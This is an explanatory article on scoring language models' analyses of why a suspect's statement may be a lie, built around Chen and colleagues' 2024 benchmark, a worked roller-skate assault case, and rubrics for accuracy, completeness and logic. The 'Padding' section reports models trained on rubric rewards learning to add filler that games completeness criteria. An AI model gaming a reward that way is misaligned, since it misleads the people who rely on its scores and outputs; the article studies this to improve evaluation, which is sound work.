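# Scoring how language models reason about lies: factual accuracy, completeness, logic and depth

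## The task: explaining why a statement may be a lie

Deception reasoning is the task of explaining, from known facts and a dialogue, why a given statement may be a lie. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a test for large language models in *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?*. The model reads the facts of a crime, the transcript of a police interrogation and one sentence from the suspect, then writes a short analysis of what is wrong with that sentence. Most earlier work on lies asked a computer only for a verdict of "lie" or "not a lie", which is either right or wrong. An analysis can get the facts right but still argue badly or miss half the evidence, so Chen and colleagues score it on four dimensions: factual accuracy, completeness, logic and depth.

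### Lying and deceiving

Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition has four conditions: the speaker must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to someone, and intend that person to believe it. Because lying requires a statement, keeping quiet is not lying, and neither is wearing a police uniform without being a police officer.

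None of the four requires the statement to be false. Suppose George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and the enemy has none. If George believes what he says, he is mistaken but has not lied.

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that you know or think is false. Unlike lying, this can be done using only true statements. For example, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers call a true statement made in order to mislead a "palter". A palter deceives only if someone is misled by it, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

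The intention to deceive is the most disputed of the conditions. A guilty man under interrogation, with overwhelming evidence against him, might say "I did not do it" with no hope that anyone will believe him. On the traditional definition he is not lying, because he does not intend to deceive anyone. The philosopher Don Fallis thinks he is lying, because he still means to communicate something he believes to be false.

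Some dataset builders hold that belief and intent determine whether a statement is a lie. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, define deception as a mismatch between what an author claims and what the author believes, whatever the facts are. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth but writes the opposite to look informed is being deceptive, even though the statement is correct. They asked people to argue for a given statement, recorded what those people believed, and labelled a text deceptive when the two differed. Language models performed close to chance when classifying these texts. When the models gave reasons, they tended to treat factual correctness as a sign of honesty, although the definition separates the two.

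In *WOLF* (2025), a test built on the party game Werewolf, a language model declares with each statement it makes whether it means to deceive, and how: by leaving out details, exaggerating or playing down true facts, drawing attention elsewhere, or inventing something. It also records its reasoning, so that a reader can tell a deliberate deception from an honest mistake. A police officer has no such declaration and must infer a speaker's belief and intent from the outside.

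### Verdict and analysis

Deception detection is the task of reaching a verdict, and it is usually measured by verdict accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct label. Researchers who work with video now find this measure inadequate. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an investigator needs to know why a system flagged a clip as deceptive, with evidence that links the behaviour to the decision. Its model writes a one-line report with four fields: visual observations, audio observations, reasoning and prediction. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to observe, reason and summarise before it answers. The model in *ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the words, then the face, then the voice, and finally checks for conflicts among them.

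All three systems still end in a verdict, and they draw much of their evidence from faces and voices. Deception reasoning in the 2024 sense instead uses a set of case facts as evidence. The question already presents the sentence as a potential lie, so the model has to explain why it may be one but does not have to decide whether it is.

That makes the task easier in one respect, since the question already supplies part of the conclusion. It also changes the kind of text the model will write. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Miah and colleagues used three datasets to compare prompts that had a model give a label and then justify it with prompts that had it reason first and then choose a label. Label-first prompting generally did better. Models that reasoned first often weighed cues for both answers, which made the text hard to connect with the label they finally picked. A model that already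 has a conclusion writes something closer to a one-sided argument. Deception reasoning requires that kind of argument, and a good score on it does not establish that the model would have suspected the sentence unprompted. The dataset could not test this because Chen and colleagues ask models only about the sentences they picked out as potential lies, although the dialogues also contain honest answers.

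### Why evidence and not gestures

Traditional deception detection looks for clues such as blinking, frowning and stuttering. Chen and colleagues leave these aside because, they argue, a liar may show no outward sign, and a judgment based on the basic facts should be more accurate. They don't test either claim, but psychologists have found considerable support for the first claim.

People all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact, fidget and look nervous. *I Told You So!*, a study of such beliefs, cites a meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues of 158 cues in 120 studies. Nearly 75% of the cues had no relation to deception, and most of the others had a weak one. People who try to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the review *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, even a combination of cues could not in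 theory raise accuracy above 70%. The review also describes a simulation in which a slight bias toward publishing positive results was enough to produce the whole published record, even if people could not use cues to detect lies at all.

What people say seems to be a better clue to lying than how they behave while saying it. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more often, and *I Told You So!* rates the strength of such verbal cues as moderate. Velutharambath and colleagues disagree, at least for written arguments. The linguistic cues they tested had almost no correlation with deception in their data, and the cues that worked in other datasets varied between datasets. Style of wording is therefore probably not much more reliable than body language. A contradiction between a statement and a known fact is stronger evidence. *Verbal Lie Detection* describes contradicting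 facts as the kind of conclusive evidence a court can use, and says that verbal methods can supply it but nonverbal ones can't.

The weakness of the approach is that it requires the facts, which police often lack during a real interrogation. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the tested model the case facts along with the transcript, so the task is more like that of a reviewer reading the file afterwards than that of the officer in the room.

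### Building the 2024 dataset

Recordings of real lies are scarce. Laboratories pay volunteers to lie, which is expensive. In a mock crime, for example, a participant takes money from an envelope and then tries not to arouse an interviewer's suspicion. Footage from courts and television seldom contains statements known to be lies, and it exposes real people. Chen and colleagues wanted to see whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could act out the mock crime instead.

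Chen and colleagues began with CAIL2018, a collection of 2.68 million Chinese criminal-law documents covering 202 types of charge. Legal experts wrote the documents in careful, standardised language. The researchers discarded the shortest documents, which leave the events unclear, and the longest, whose facts are too complicated for a short dialogue, then sampled at random from the rest.

GPT-4 then processed each sampled document in two stages. It first extracted the passage that recounts the events, leaving out the charges and convictions, which would have removed the uncertainty from the interrogation. It then divided the passage into actions, each a continuous, specific piece of behaviour by particular people within a period of time. One annotator checked 100 samples, and GPT-4 scored 98 for extracting the right content in two stages, compared with 69 when it did both at once.

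GPT-4 then created gaps in the officer's knowledge. An action can have up to seven components: who did it, to whom, with what instrument, from what starting point, toward what destination, at what time and in what place. GPT-4 masked one component of each action at random, replacing a weapon with "something" or an address with "someplace". In the dialogue, the suspect would know the complete actions and the officer only the masked ones. The officer was also taught to use three types of question: neutral questions (what did you have for breakfast?) to relax the suspect, control questions (what is your name?) to get a baseline of honest answers, and relevant questions about the crime itself.

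At first, two copies of GPT-4 played the roles, but their conversations gradually got out of control, and the quality had dropped badly by the end. Chen and colleagues then had a single GPT-4 write the entire dialogue, which kept it coherent. However, the same model now writes both the questions and the answers, so the officer's ignorance is only scripted.

Finally, Chen and colleagues chose one potential lie from each dialogue by hand and removed dialogues that had unnatural parts or no potential lie. That left 191 dialogues, which averaged 34.93 turns and cost under $2 each. To check how natural they sounded, Chen and colleagues had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, rate ten of them on a five-point scale. The average was 3.88, against 4.00 for ten human dialogues. Eight human annotators gave the synthetic dialogues an average of 3.70. These samples are small, and the human dialogues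 came from IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional conversations, so the ratings show only that the transcripts read like plausible conversation, not how closely they resemble a Chinese police interview.

### The roller-skate case

Chen and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with one case from the Fengnan District of Tangshan. At about 9 p.m. on 16 July 2011, Zhang and several companions, including Xie and Wang, demanded a phone number from Feng on a pedestrian square. When Feng refused, they kept harassing Feng verbally. Other people intervened, and Zhang and Wang attacked them with roller skates while Xie and others punched and kicked them. Ma suffered light injuries, and Xue and Tao suffered minor ones. The following February, somebody recognised Zhang as a suspect in another case and called the police. When officers stopped his car, Zhang stabbed one of them with a knife and fled.

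GPT-4 broke this account into four actions and masked one detail in each.

| Action | What the officer does not know |
|---|---|
| Zhang, Xie and Wang demand Feng's phone number on the square | When it happened |
| Zhang and Wang attack Ma, Tao and Xue with roller skates; Xie and others use fists and feet | What Zhang and Wang used |
| Someone spots Zhang in a black car without a licence plate and reports him | Where it happened |
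| Zhang injures a police officer with a knife and flees | What he used |

The masking does not fully hide the date of the demand. The officer has no date for it, but the second action, part of the same incident, is still dated 16 July 2011.

During the interrogation, the officer asks what tools people used in the fight, and the suspect answers, "I remember someone might have used roller skates." Chen and colleagues chose this sentence as the potential lie, writing that the suspect may be lying "or at least attempting to downplay" what he did. They use the example to distinguish their task from misinformation detection, which checks claims against facts. Their task includes such checks but also examines ambiguous expressions.

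According to the case file, Zhang himself held the skates, together with Wang, and the plainest problem with his statement is that "someone" conceals this. By saying "might have", he also presents something he did himself as something he is unsure about. The beginning of the sentence fits badly with the rest, because a man who remembers the roller skates could be expected to remember using them. He also has an obvious motive, since a bystander with a hazy memory bears less blame for three injured people than one of the two men who swung the skates.

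In the officer's version of the second action, Zhang and Wang already use "unknown tools". Oddly, the suspect names the tool, the one detail the officer was missing, but is vague about the detail the officer already had. An analysis that accused him of hiding the weapon would therefore be wrong.

The sentence is also literally true, since someone did use roller skates. By the traditional definition, Zhang lies only if he says something he believes to be false, and the best candidate is the uncertainty he expresses with "might have". Without that, his answer is a palter, much like Mary's answer about Valentino. The term "potential lie" covers both possibilities, and a careful analyst would specify which one they are alleging.

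### Grading an analysis

An analysis is harder to mark than a verdict because it is free text, and two good analyses may have almost no sentences in common. Chen and colleagues considered multiple-choice questions but rejected them, because plausible options are hard to write for this task and would limit what a model could answer. Instead, they scored the written analyses with three tools that appear in most of the recent work of this kind.

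The first is a rubric, a written guide that describes each score. Usually one description covers a range of scores, called a band. Each of the four dimensions has its own rubric, scored from 0 to 10, so a grader can give an analysis 8 for logic and 4 for depth.

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output with a rubric. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, which reads the facts, the dialogue, the potential lie and the analysis, and returns a score. Since a model that grades other models may be biased, they also hired eight people to grade with the same rubrics. This concern was reasonable because GPT-4 had already extracted the facts and written the interrogations. Song and colleagues trained a small judge model that answers only yes or no, instead of scoring on a ten-point scale, when asked whether a description of a face or a voice is accurate and comprehensive. They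 use its answers as a reward in training.

The remaining tool is a reference answer, which the grader compares with the model's answer. Chen and colleagues provide one, which they call a "possible answer", for the completeness score, because to notice what an analysis left out, the grader has to know what it could have mentioned. Zhang and colleagues compare outputs with a reference without using a judge model. They convert the evidence a model cites and the correct evidence into numerical representations of their meaning, and count a match when the two are similar enough, so "looking away" can match "gaze aversion". This method measures overlap in content, so a list of correct observations would score well even if it were in no logical order.

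The four dimensions, in brief:

- **Factual accuracy**: whether the claims in the analysis agree with the known facts.
- **Completeness**: whether it covers all the evidence that matters.
- **Logic**: whether the reasons hang together and support the conclusion.
- **Depth**: whether it explains motives and underlying reasons and does more than restate facts.

Chen and colleagues call factual accuracy "accuracy". The longer name avoids confusion with verdict accuracy, since a model can reach the right verdict for factually wrong reasons.

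The 2024 study tested models that are now outdated, so its ranking doesn't show what current models can do. Chen and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and last revised it that August. The eleven models they tested include GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several small Chinese models. By June 2026, Zhang and colleagues were using Gemini 3 Pro as a baseline.

The scoring scheme is the part that has lasted, and later researchers have drawn similar distinctions while working with quite different evidence. Song and colleagues' judge model checks factual accuracy and completeness. Huang and colleagues audited 100 of their model's reports by hand and sorted the faulty reasoning into three kinds: logical arguments that started from a false observation, incoherent arguments, and arguments that relied on a single cue. These are failures of factual accuracy, logic and, roughly,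 completeness. Their three categories don't cover an analysis that is correct and coherent but shallow, which the depth criterion is meant to identify.

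## Factual accuracy and completeness

An analysis gives reasons for thinking that a statement is a lie. Factual accuracy is whether those reasons are true, and completeness is whether the analysis includes all the important ones. An analysis can be accurate but incomplete. For example, someone who writes only that Zhang used the roller skates himself makes no mistakes, but leaves out the wording of his answer, which is what makes it suspicious. An analysis can also be complete but contain a falsehood, as when someone covers the wording, the injuries and the motive but invents a witness.

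### The 2024 rubrics

Under Chen and colleagues' accuracy rubric, an analysis earns 9 or 10 points if all or almost all of its arguments strictly agree with the known facts. It earns 7 or 8 if most of them agree and only a few details are inaccurate. An analysis with more errors scores below 7.

For completeness, the judge model compares the analysis with a reference answer, the "possible answer".

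| Points | What the analysis is like |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Extremely one-sided or missing most of the content, with almost no resemblance to the possible answer |
| 3–5 | Covers some key aspects but has clear omissions; some resemblance |
| 6–7 | Covers most key aspects and may lack some details; high similarity |
| 8 | Covers all key aspects; highly consistent with the possible answer |
| 9–10 | Highly consistent with the possible answer, and adds insights of its own |

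Chen and colleagues do not say how many errors are "a few" or which aspects are "key", so scores depend heavily on the judge. The wording of the accuracy and completeness rubrics also overlaps, since an analysis in the top accuracy band must have no obvious omissions.

The sample analysis of the roller-skate case could get a 9 from a lenient judge or a 7 from a strict one. It refers to "clear evidence or witness testimony" about the skates. The case facts establish that Zhang and Wang used them, but include no witness, and the officer's version lists only "unknown tools". The analysis also describes Zhang's answer as contradicting the facts, although someone did use roller skates, so the answer is misleading but not strictly false. Its other observations are correct, namely that the answer is vague, lacks detail and puts the responsibility on an unnamed person.

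### Three meanings of "accuracy"

Factual accuracy covers only whether the claims in the analysis are correct, not whether the suspect's statement is true or the verdict on it is right.

Zhang's statement is true as far as it goes, but "lie" may still be the correct verdict if he was only pretending to be unsure. An analyst who defends that verdict by writing that Zhang concealed the weapon makes a false claim, because Zhang named it. Conversely, if an honest bystander misremembered the skates as baseball bats, the statement would be false and "lie" would be the wrong verdict, but an analyst who wrote that nobody in the case file used a bat would be accurate.

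Language models can confuse factual accuracy with honesty. When the models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested wrongly called an honest text deceptive, their most common reason was that it misrepresented facts or science. When they missed a deception, they often cited an honest tone or a consistent story. One model, Mistral, rarely reasoned about intent and often labelled factually wrong statements truthful if they sounded plausible or confident. A judge model that makes the same mistake might mark down a correct analysis of Zhang's answer because the answer is true.

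Some newer benchmarks give one score for detecting lies and another for explaining them. *MISID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with recordings of social strategy games in which players deceive and vote each other out. To score an explanation, a judge model compares it with a set of key facts and a standard line of reasoning. The comparison with key facts is closer to a measure of completeness than of factual accuracy, because the scoring formula has no separate term for false claims that a model adds.

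### Counting claims and points

Phrases like "most" and "almost all" suggest a proportion, and a grader can calculate one, as Jafari, Allan and Iyyer did in *Beyond Precision* (2026) for biographies and other long factual answers. They call their two measures precision and recall. Applied to deception reasoning, these become:

- **Factual accuracy** = supported claims ÷ all claims in the analysis
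- **Completeness** = reference points covered ÷ all reference points

A reference point is one piece of evidence that a full analysis should mention. In Jafari and colleagues' procedure, a language model first splits the answer into short, self-contained claims. A judge model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported, and only supported claims count towards precision. For recall, the judge checks each reference fact and marks it as covered only if a careful reader who had seen only the answer could be confident of it.

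Suppose an analysis of the roller-skate case makes five claims, and the reference list has four points: Zhang used the skates himself, he says "someone" instead of naming himself, he says "might have" about his own action, and the attack injured three people.

| Claim | Supported? | Reference point covered |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang attacked people with roller skates | Yes | His own use of the skates |
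| Zhang says "someone" and does not name himself | Yes | "Someone" |
| Zhang says "might have" about something he did himself | Yes | "Might have" |
| Wang used roller skates too | Yes | None |
| Zhang hit Feng with a skate | No | None |

The last claim is false because Feng was the person who refused to give a phone number, while the victims of the attack were Ma, Tao and Xue. Four of the five claims have support, so accuracy is 0.80. The analysis covers three of the four points, so completeness is 0.75.

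Now the analyst adds two claims. The first, that the attack injured Ma, Xue and Tao, is true and fills the gap. The second, that Xie used a knife in the fight, is false. Xie used fists and feet, and the only knife in the file is the one Zhang used months later to get away from the police. Accuracy falls to 5 out of 7, or 0.71, and completeness rises to 4 out of 4, or 1.00. Whether the longer analysis is better depends on its purpose. An officer planning the next interview may want every lead, but a prosecutor who repeats the false claim about the knife in court could damage the case.

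These figures depend on how the grader splits the text into claims. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) splits any sentence that combines several statements, so a sentence crediting George Orwell with two books becomes two claims. By that rule, the injuries to Ma, Xue and Tao are three claims, and the accuracy of the same analysis is 7 out of 9, or 0.78. Anyone comparing two models has to split both models' answers the same way.

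Claims about Zhang's state of mind are harder to count. Neither the case file nor the transcript could confirm that he was afraid of prison, so a strict grader would label that claim "not supported", and an analyst would lose accuracy for discussing motive. How graders treat such claims matters because "not supported" was the most common label for every model and dataset that Jafari and colleagues tested. It seems fairer to count only claims that the file or transcript could confirm or refute, and to judge the rest under logic and depth.

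A simple count also treats every point as equally important. Jafari and colleagues have a judge rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is, then use these ratings to weight recall. If the four points in Zhang's case had weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, an analysis that missed only the injuries would score 10 out of 12, or 0.83. One that missed only Zhang's use of the skates would score 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Without weights, both would score 0.75.

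The simple count also doesn't distinguish leaving a point out from getting it wrong. GAMUT, a benchmark from a team at Meta, penalizes errors more than omissions (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*). It has about 15 checks for each of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. An answer gets one point for meeting a check, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing for missing it. It loses two points for contradicting a check. The total is divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice. An analysis that covers three of Zhang's four points and omits the injuries would score 0.75. If it instead states that the attack injured nobody, it would score (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.20.

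Omissions were much more common than contradictions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%; it missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted 2.6%, the lowest share of the 14 models, so grading on contradictions alone would have ranked it first, but it missed 38.6% and came third. Models may omit less when reasoning about deception, because the prompt contains the facts, whereas these models had to identify the object in the photograph and supply the facts themselves.

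### Where the reference answer comes from

Of the four prompts in the 2024 study, only the completeness prompt supplies a reference answer. Chen and colleagues tell the judge to treat it as "a reliable answer scoring 8 or above", but they do not make clear who wrote it. They say they chose a potential lie and "generate reasoning results", and they print the roller-skate sample as an illustration without saying whether a human or a model wrote it.

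The word "generate" suggests that a language model wrote the reference answers, and GPT-4 produced most of the rest of the dataset. If GPT-4 also wrote the references, the GPT-4 judge was comparing every analysis with GPT-4's own work, which would have favoured models that reason like GPT-4. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about benchmarks for research reports that use model-written reports as references, and calls it circularity. Errors in the references could also distort the scores. If the printed sample is typical, an analysis that sensibly left out the unsupported witness testimony would resemble the reference less.

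The origin of the references is better documented for other benchmarks. For MISID, language models drafted the labels and four human annotators checked them. For GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the checks and people revised them over several rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge and the top-scoring model, so Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues regraded everything with Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same ranking. This is good evidence that Gemini did not favour its own answers as a judge. The regrading can't show whether Gemini benefited from having drafted the checklist, because both judges used it.

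### Sound reasons that the reference answer lacks

An analyst might notice something that the writer of the reference answer did not. One good observation missing from the printed sample is that Zhang named the tool, the detail the officer lacked, but was vague about who had used it, which the officer already knew.

Under the 2024 rubric, this observation can raise the score from 8 to 9 or 10 if the analysis already matches the possible answer. If it replaces a point in the possible answer, the score falls, because every band up to 8 rewards similarity. An analysis that is as good as the reference but argues from different evidence therefore cannot get the top marks. Under the counting formula, the observation adds a supported claim to the accuracy score but does not affect completeness.

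Any fixed list has this problem to some degree. Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to define the exact set of facts an answer should include, so they measure completeness against a chosen collection of texts. They assume the collection contains all the key information and filter out the irrelevant parts. In deception reasoning, the case file and the transcript already form such a collection, which makes completeness easier to measure. But the point about the tool comes from comparing what the officer knew, what Zhang said and what the file shows. Neither text states it, and nobody can list all such comparisons in advance.

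GAMUT partly addresses this problem with what it calls a flexible list. When a question has many acceptable answers, the check requires a minimum number of them, such as two out of seven, and an answer that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score. In the benchmark, 86% of questions needed at least one flexible list. A check for Zhang's case could require the analyst to identify at least two ways his wording plays down his role, with "I remember", "someone" and "might have" all acceptable answers.

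A grader who finds a sound new reason can also add it to the reference list and regrade every analysis. In the example with four reference points, an analysis with three of them plus the new one would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, and one with all four but not the new one would fall from 1.00 to 0.80. Scores from before and after the change would not be comparable, so the regrading has to happen before anyone publishes a ranking.

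### Evidence that the speaker was honest

A complete answer should also include opposing evidence. Dejl and colleagues count an answer as incomplete if it presents only one view when the sources conflict. They tested their measures on the existing datasets WikiContradict and ConflictBank, in which the background texts disagree and the answers reflect only some of them.

Some evidence favours Zhang. When the officer asked about tools, he named the right one, though someone set on hiding the facts could have said he did not know. His sentence is literally true. The fight involved several attackers and several victims and happened almost seven months before the police stopped his car, so some of his memories may have been hazy. None of this evidence is strong, since few people would forget hitting someone with a roller skate, but a reader deciding how seriously to take the accusation would want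 to know it.

The printed sample mentions no evidence of honesty, although it ends by calling for further investigation. If the possible answers are equally one-sided, an analyst gains nothing by including such evidence and may lose points for resembling the reference less. The question also steers models away from this evidence, since it asks why the sentence may be a lie. Yet Chen and colleagues also tell the judge to check whether the analysis considers "all relevant information and details", and evidence of honesty is clearly relevant.

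Adding it to the reference list would fix this. The list would then have four points against Zhang and two in his favour. An analysis that covered only the case against him would score 4 out of 6, or 0.67, while one that missed a point against him but included both in his favour would score 5 out of 6, or 0.83. The analysis only has to mention this evidence to get credit for completeness, and the logic and depth scores cover how well it weighs the evidence.

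### Padding

The easiest way to raise a completeness score is to write more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that, when trained with rubric scores as the reward, learn to add filler that satisfies the completeness criteria without adding substance. In one such training run, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria that reward including something, but length had almost no relation to criteria that reward avoiding something, such as an error. The study does not establish that the criteria caused the growth. It notes that each extra claim could be wrong, so such padding should eventually lower factual accuracy.

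Jafari and colleagues saw that trade-off in one of the six models they tested. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o mini reached nearly the same recall, 42.6%, with fewer claims, about five per reference fact, and had the highest precision, 38.6%.

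A writer can raise an accuracy score without fixing any mistakes by adding statements that are obviously true. *Core* (2024) warns that obvious or repeated facts may inflate a score based on counting claims. In the first version of the roller-skate analysis, four of the five claims are supported. Adding ten claims such as that Fengnan is a district, that the officer asked a question and that Zhang answered it raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.93 (14 out of 15), even though the false claim about Feng is still there. Completeness stays at 0.75 because none of the new claims covers a reference point. A grader can prevent this inflation by dropping repeated and uninformative claims before counting.

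Scoring the two dimensions together therefore keeps most padding from improving a response's scores, because false filler lowers accuracy and trivial filler doesn't raise completeness. The exception is copying out the entire case file, which would be accurate and would cover every reference point that is simply a fact from the file, including Zhang's use of the skates and the injuries. It would miss the points about "someone" and "might have", which concern how his words relate to the facts, so a good reference list needs both kinds of point.

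### A checklist instead of a reference answer

Sharma and colleagues score answers against criteria written by human experts, without a reference answer. Their benchmark tests "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 requests. Each request has between 20 and 43 criteria, 2,593 in total, all written without help from language models. One expert drafted the request and its criteria, a second revised them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes.

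Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults such as factual errors. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. A judge model gives each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the report satisfies it fully, partly or not at all. The score is the weighted sum of these values divided by the sum of the positive weights.

One request is for a report on whether social media has done society more good than harm. Three of the criteria are covering at least five areas of society (+5), mentioning laws or other policy responses (+3), and making blanket statements without citations (−4). A report that satisfies the first, fails the second and partly satisfies the third scores 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 out of a possible 8, or 0.375. Sharma and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which a partly satisfied criterion counts as not satisfied. This is more lenient for negative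 criteria because a partial fault no longer loses points, so the same report scores 5 out of 8, or 0.625.

With partial credit, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's system 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. In a typical task, 45% to 50% of the failures involved implicit criteria, which cover things that the request does not mention but a well-informed reader would expect. A judge without a checklist would also be most likely to overlook these omissions. The citations again showed a tension between coverage and accuracy. Gemini's reports had 111 citations, of which 81% were accurate (about 90 accurate and 21 inaccurate), while Perplexity's had 31, of which 90% were accurate (about 28 accurate and 3 inaccurate).

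Scoring reports against a checklist may still reward padding. Longer reports from the Gemini and OpenAI systems scored somewhat higher, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.28. Sharma and colleagues think this is mostly because longer reports contain more information. But they acknowledge that the judges may simply favour length, and that only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content constant could settle the question.

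Judge models agreed with human experts fairly well when choosing between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", scoring 0.72 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When they could also choose "partly satisfied", agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Adding short examples to a criterion improved agreement slightly, but having a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail lowered it by about 20 percentage points. So longer descriptions of each band in the 2024 rubrics would not necessarily make the scores more reliable.

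A checklist for Zhang's answer might give 5 points for stating that he used the skates himself, 4 for explaining what "someone" conceals, 3 for "might have", 2 for the injuries and 2 for noticing that he named the tool when asked. It might subtract 4 for falsely accusing him of hiding the tool. An analyst who met the first three criteria but made the false accusation would get 8 out of 16, or 0.50. So would an analyst who made no errors but mentioned only his use of the skates and "might have". Only the list of satisfied criteria distinguishes the two, which is a reason to report accuracy and completeness separately even when both come from one checklist.

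The other drawback of checklists is the time they take. Sharma and colleagues put more than 2,800 hours of human work into their 101 requests, or about 28 hours each. At that rate, checklists for the 191 interrogations in the 2024 dataset would take about 5,300 hours, although a single sentence from a suspect probably needs fewer criteria than a research report.

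## Logic: from a false statement to a lie

An analysis can list true facts about a suspect and still give no good reason to think he lied. The logic score covers the connection between the facts and the conclusion. Chen and colleagues define logic as whether the reasoning is coherent and well organised, and expect a model to use common sense as well as formal inference. Their rubric has four bands.

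| Points | What the analysis is like |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Almost no coherence; guesswork, with no clear connection between evidence and conclusion, or no evidence at all |
| 3–5 | Some coherence, but noticeable gaps or errors; relevant evidence, misused or insufficient |
| 6–8 | Strong coherence and few gaps; appropriate and sufficient evidence; clear organisation |
| 9–10 | Almost no gaps; evidence that strongly supports the conclusion; very clear organisation, possibly new insights |

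These descriptions mix the quality of the argument with the quality of its layout, so a weak argument under four tidy headings could score higher than it deserves. The rubric also doesn't specify whether the evidence has to be true. The judge is given the case facts, so it might penalize the same factual error under both factual accuracy and logic.

### Coherence, support and soundness

An argument is coherent if its statements do not contradict one another. It has support if its premises, supposing they are true, make the conclusion likely. It is sound if it has support and its premises are in fact true. (Logic textbooks usually reserve "sound" for arguments whose premises guarantee the conclusion, but no analysis of a lie can meet that standard.)

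Here is an invented analysis of Zhang's answer, "I remember someone might have used roller skates":

> Zhang was the only attacker who used roller skates. Nobody forgets hitting people with a roller skate. So "someone" can only mean Zhang, and by adding "might have" he is pretending not to know what he did.

The argument is coherent, and the premises would make the conclusion likely if they were true. But Wang used roller skates too, so "someone" could mean Wang. The analysis should get a high score for logic and a lower one for factual accuracy, because it is factually wrong.

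Another invented analysis has the opposite problem:

> Zhang and his companions harassed Feng for a phone number. Months later, Zhang was driving a car without a licence plate, and he stabbed a police officer and fled. He is therefore lying about the roller skates.

Every claim before the conclusion is correct, and none contradicts another. But they show at most that Zhang is willing to break the law, and a violent man can still answer honestly about roller skates. The analysis therefore deserves full marks for accuracy and very few for logic. If it also said that Zhang had forgotten the fight and was hiding what he remembered of it, the analysis would be incoherent as well.

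Researchers who evaluate step-by-step reasoning in other fields make a similar distinction. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls a step "grounded" if it agrees with the information in the question and "valid" if it follows from earlier steps. Suppose a model writes that Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

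Some of the work surveyed by Lee and Hockenmaier counts a step as valid only if earlier steps entail it, while other work requires only that it not contradict them. Neither standard suits deception reasoning. No case file entails that a suspect meant to mislead, so every analysis would fail the strict standard. The licence-plate analysis would pass the lenient one. Requiring earlier steps to make a conclusion likely falls between the two, but a grader then has to judge how likely the conclusion must be.

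### Rating facts and logic separately

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people rate facts and logic separately. R3 is a family of reward models, which score the output of other models. Its training data included explanations of scores written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. To check the quality of these explanations, the team had raters score 93 of them from 1 to 3 for factual correctness and again for logical coherence. The team told raters to judge coherence by internal consistency, and pointed out that reasoning can be factually wrong but still coherent.

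The averages were 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. One rater gave all ten explanations they rated full marks for facts but an average of only 2.6 for logic, so people can accept an explanation's facts and still find fault with its logic. The evidence is thin, though. The raters helped write the paper, and the numbers of explanations they each rated add up to 93, which suggests that only one person rated each explanation. Nearly every score was also close to the maximum, so there were few bad explanations on which the two ratings could differ.

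Some rubrics in the R3 training data combine factual accuracy and logic in a single score. In one example, a response claims there are 30 prime numbers between 1 and 100, when there are 25. Its rubric gives the lowest score to answers that are entirely false and have no logical foundation, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which fault the grader found.

A grader can also mistake a believable conclusion for a well-supported one. Psychologists call this a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments in which language models favoured plausible conclusions to syllogisms whether or not they followed from the premises. A competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) penalised systems for this on 960 syllogisms, some with believable content and some without:

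Score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, and a content effect of 1 divides the accuracy by about 1.7.

A judge model that grades analyses of Zhang's answer also receives the file, which shows that he used the skates. It may give the licence-plate analysis too much credit because the file makes the conclusion "he is lying" so believable. To check for this, the model could grade the "only attacker" analysis twice, once with the real file and once with an altered file in which Wang used his fists. The accuracy score should rise with the altered file, and the logic score should stay the same.

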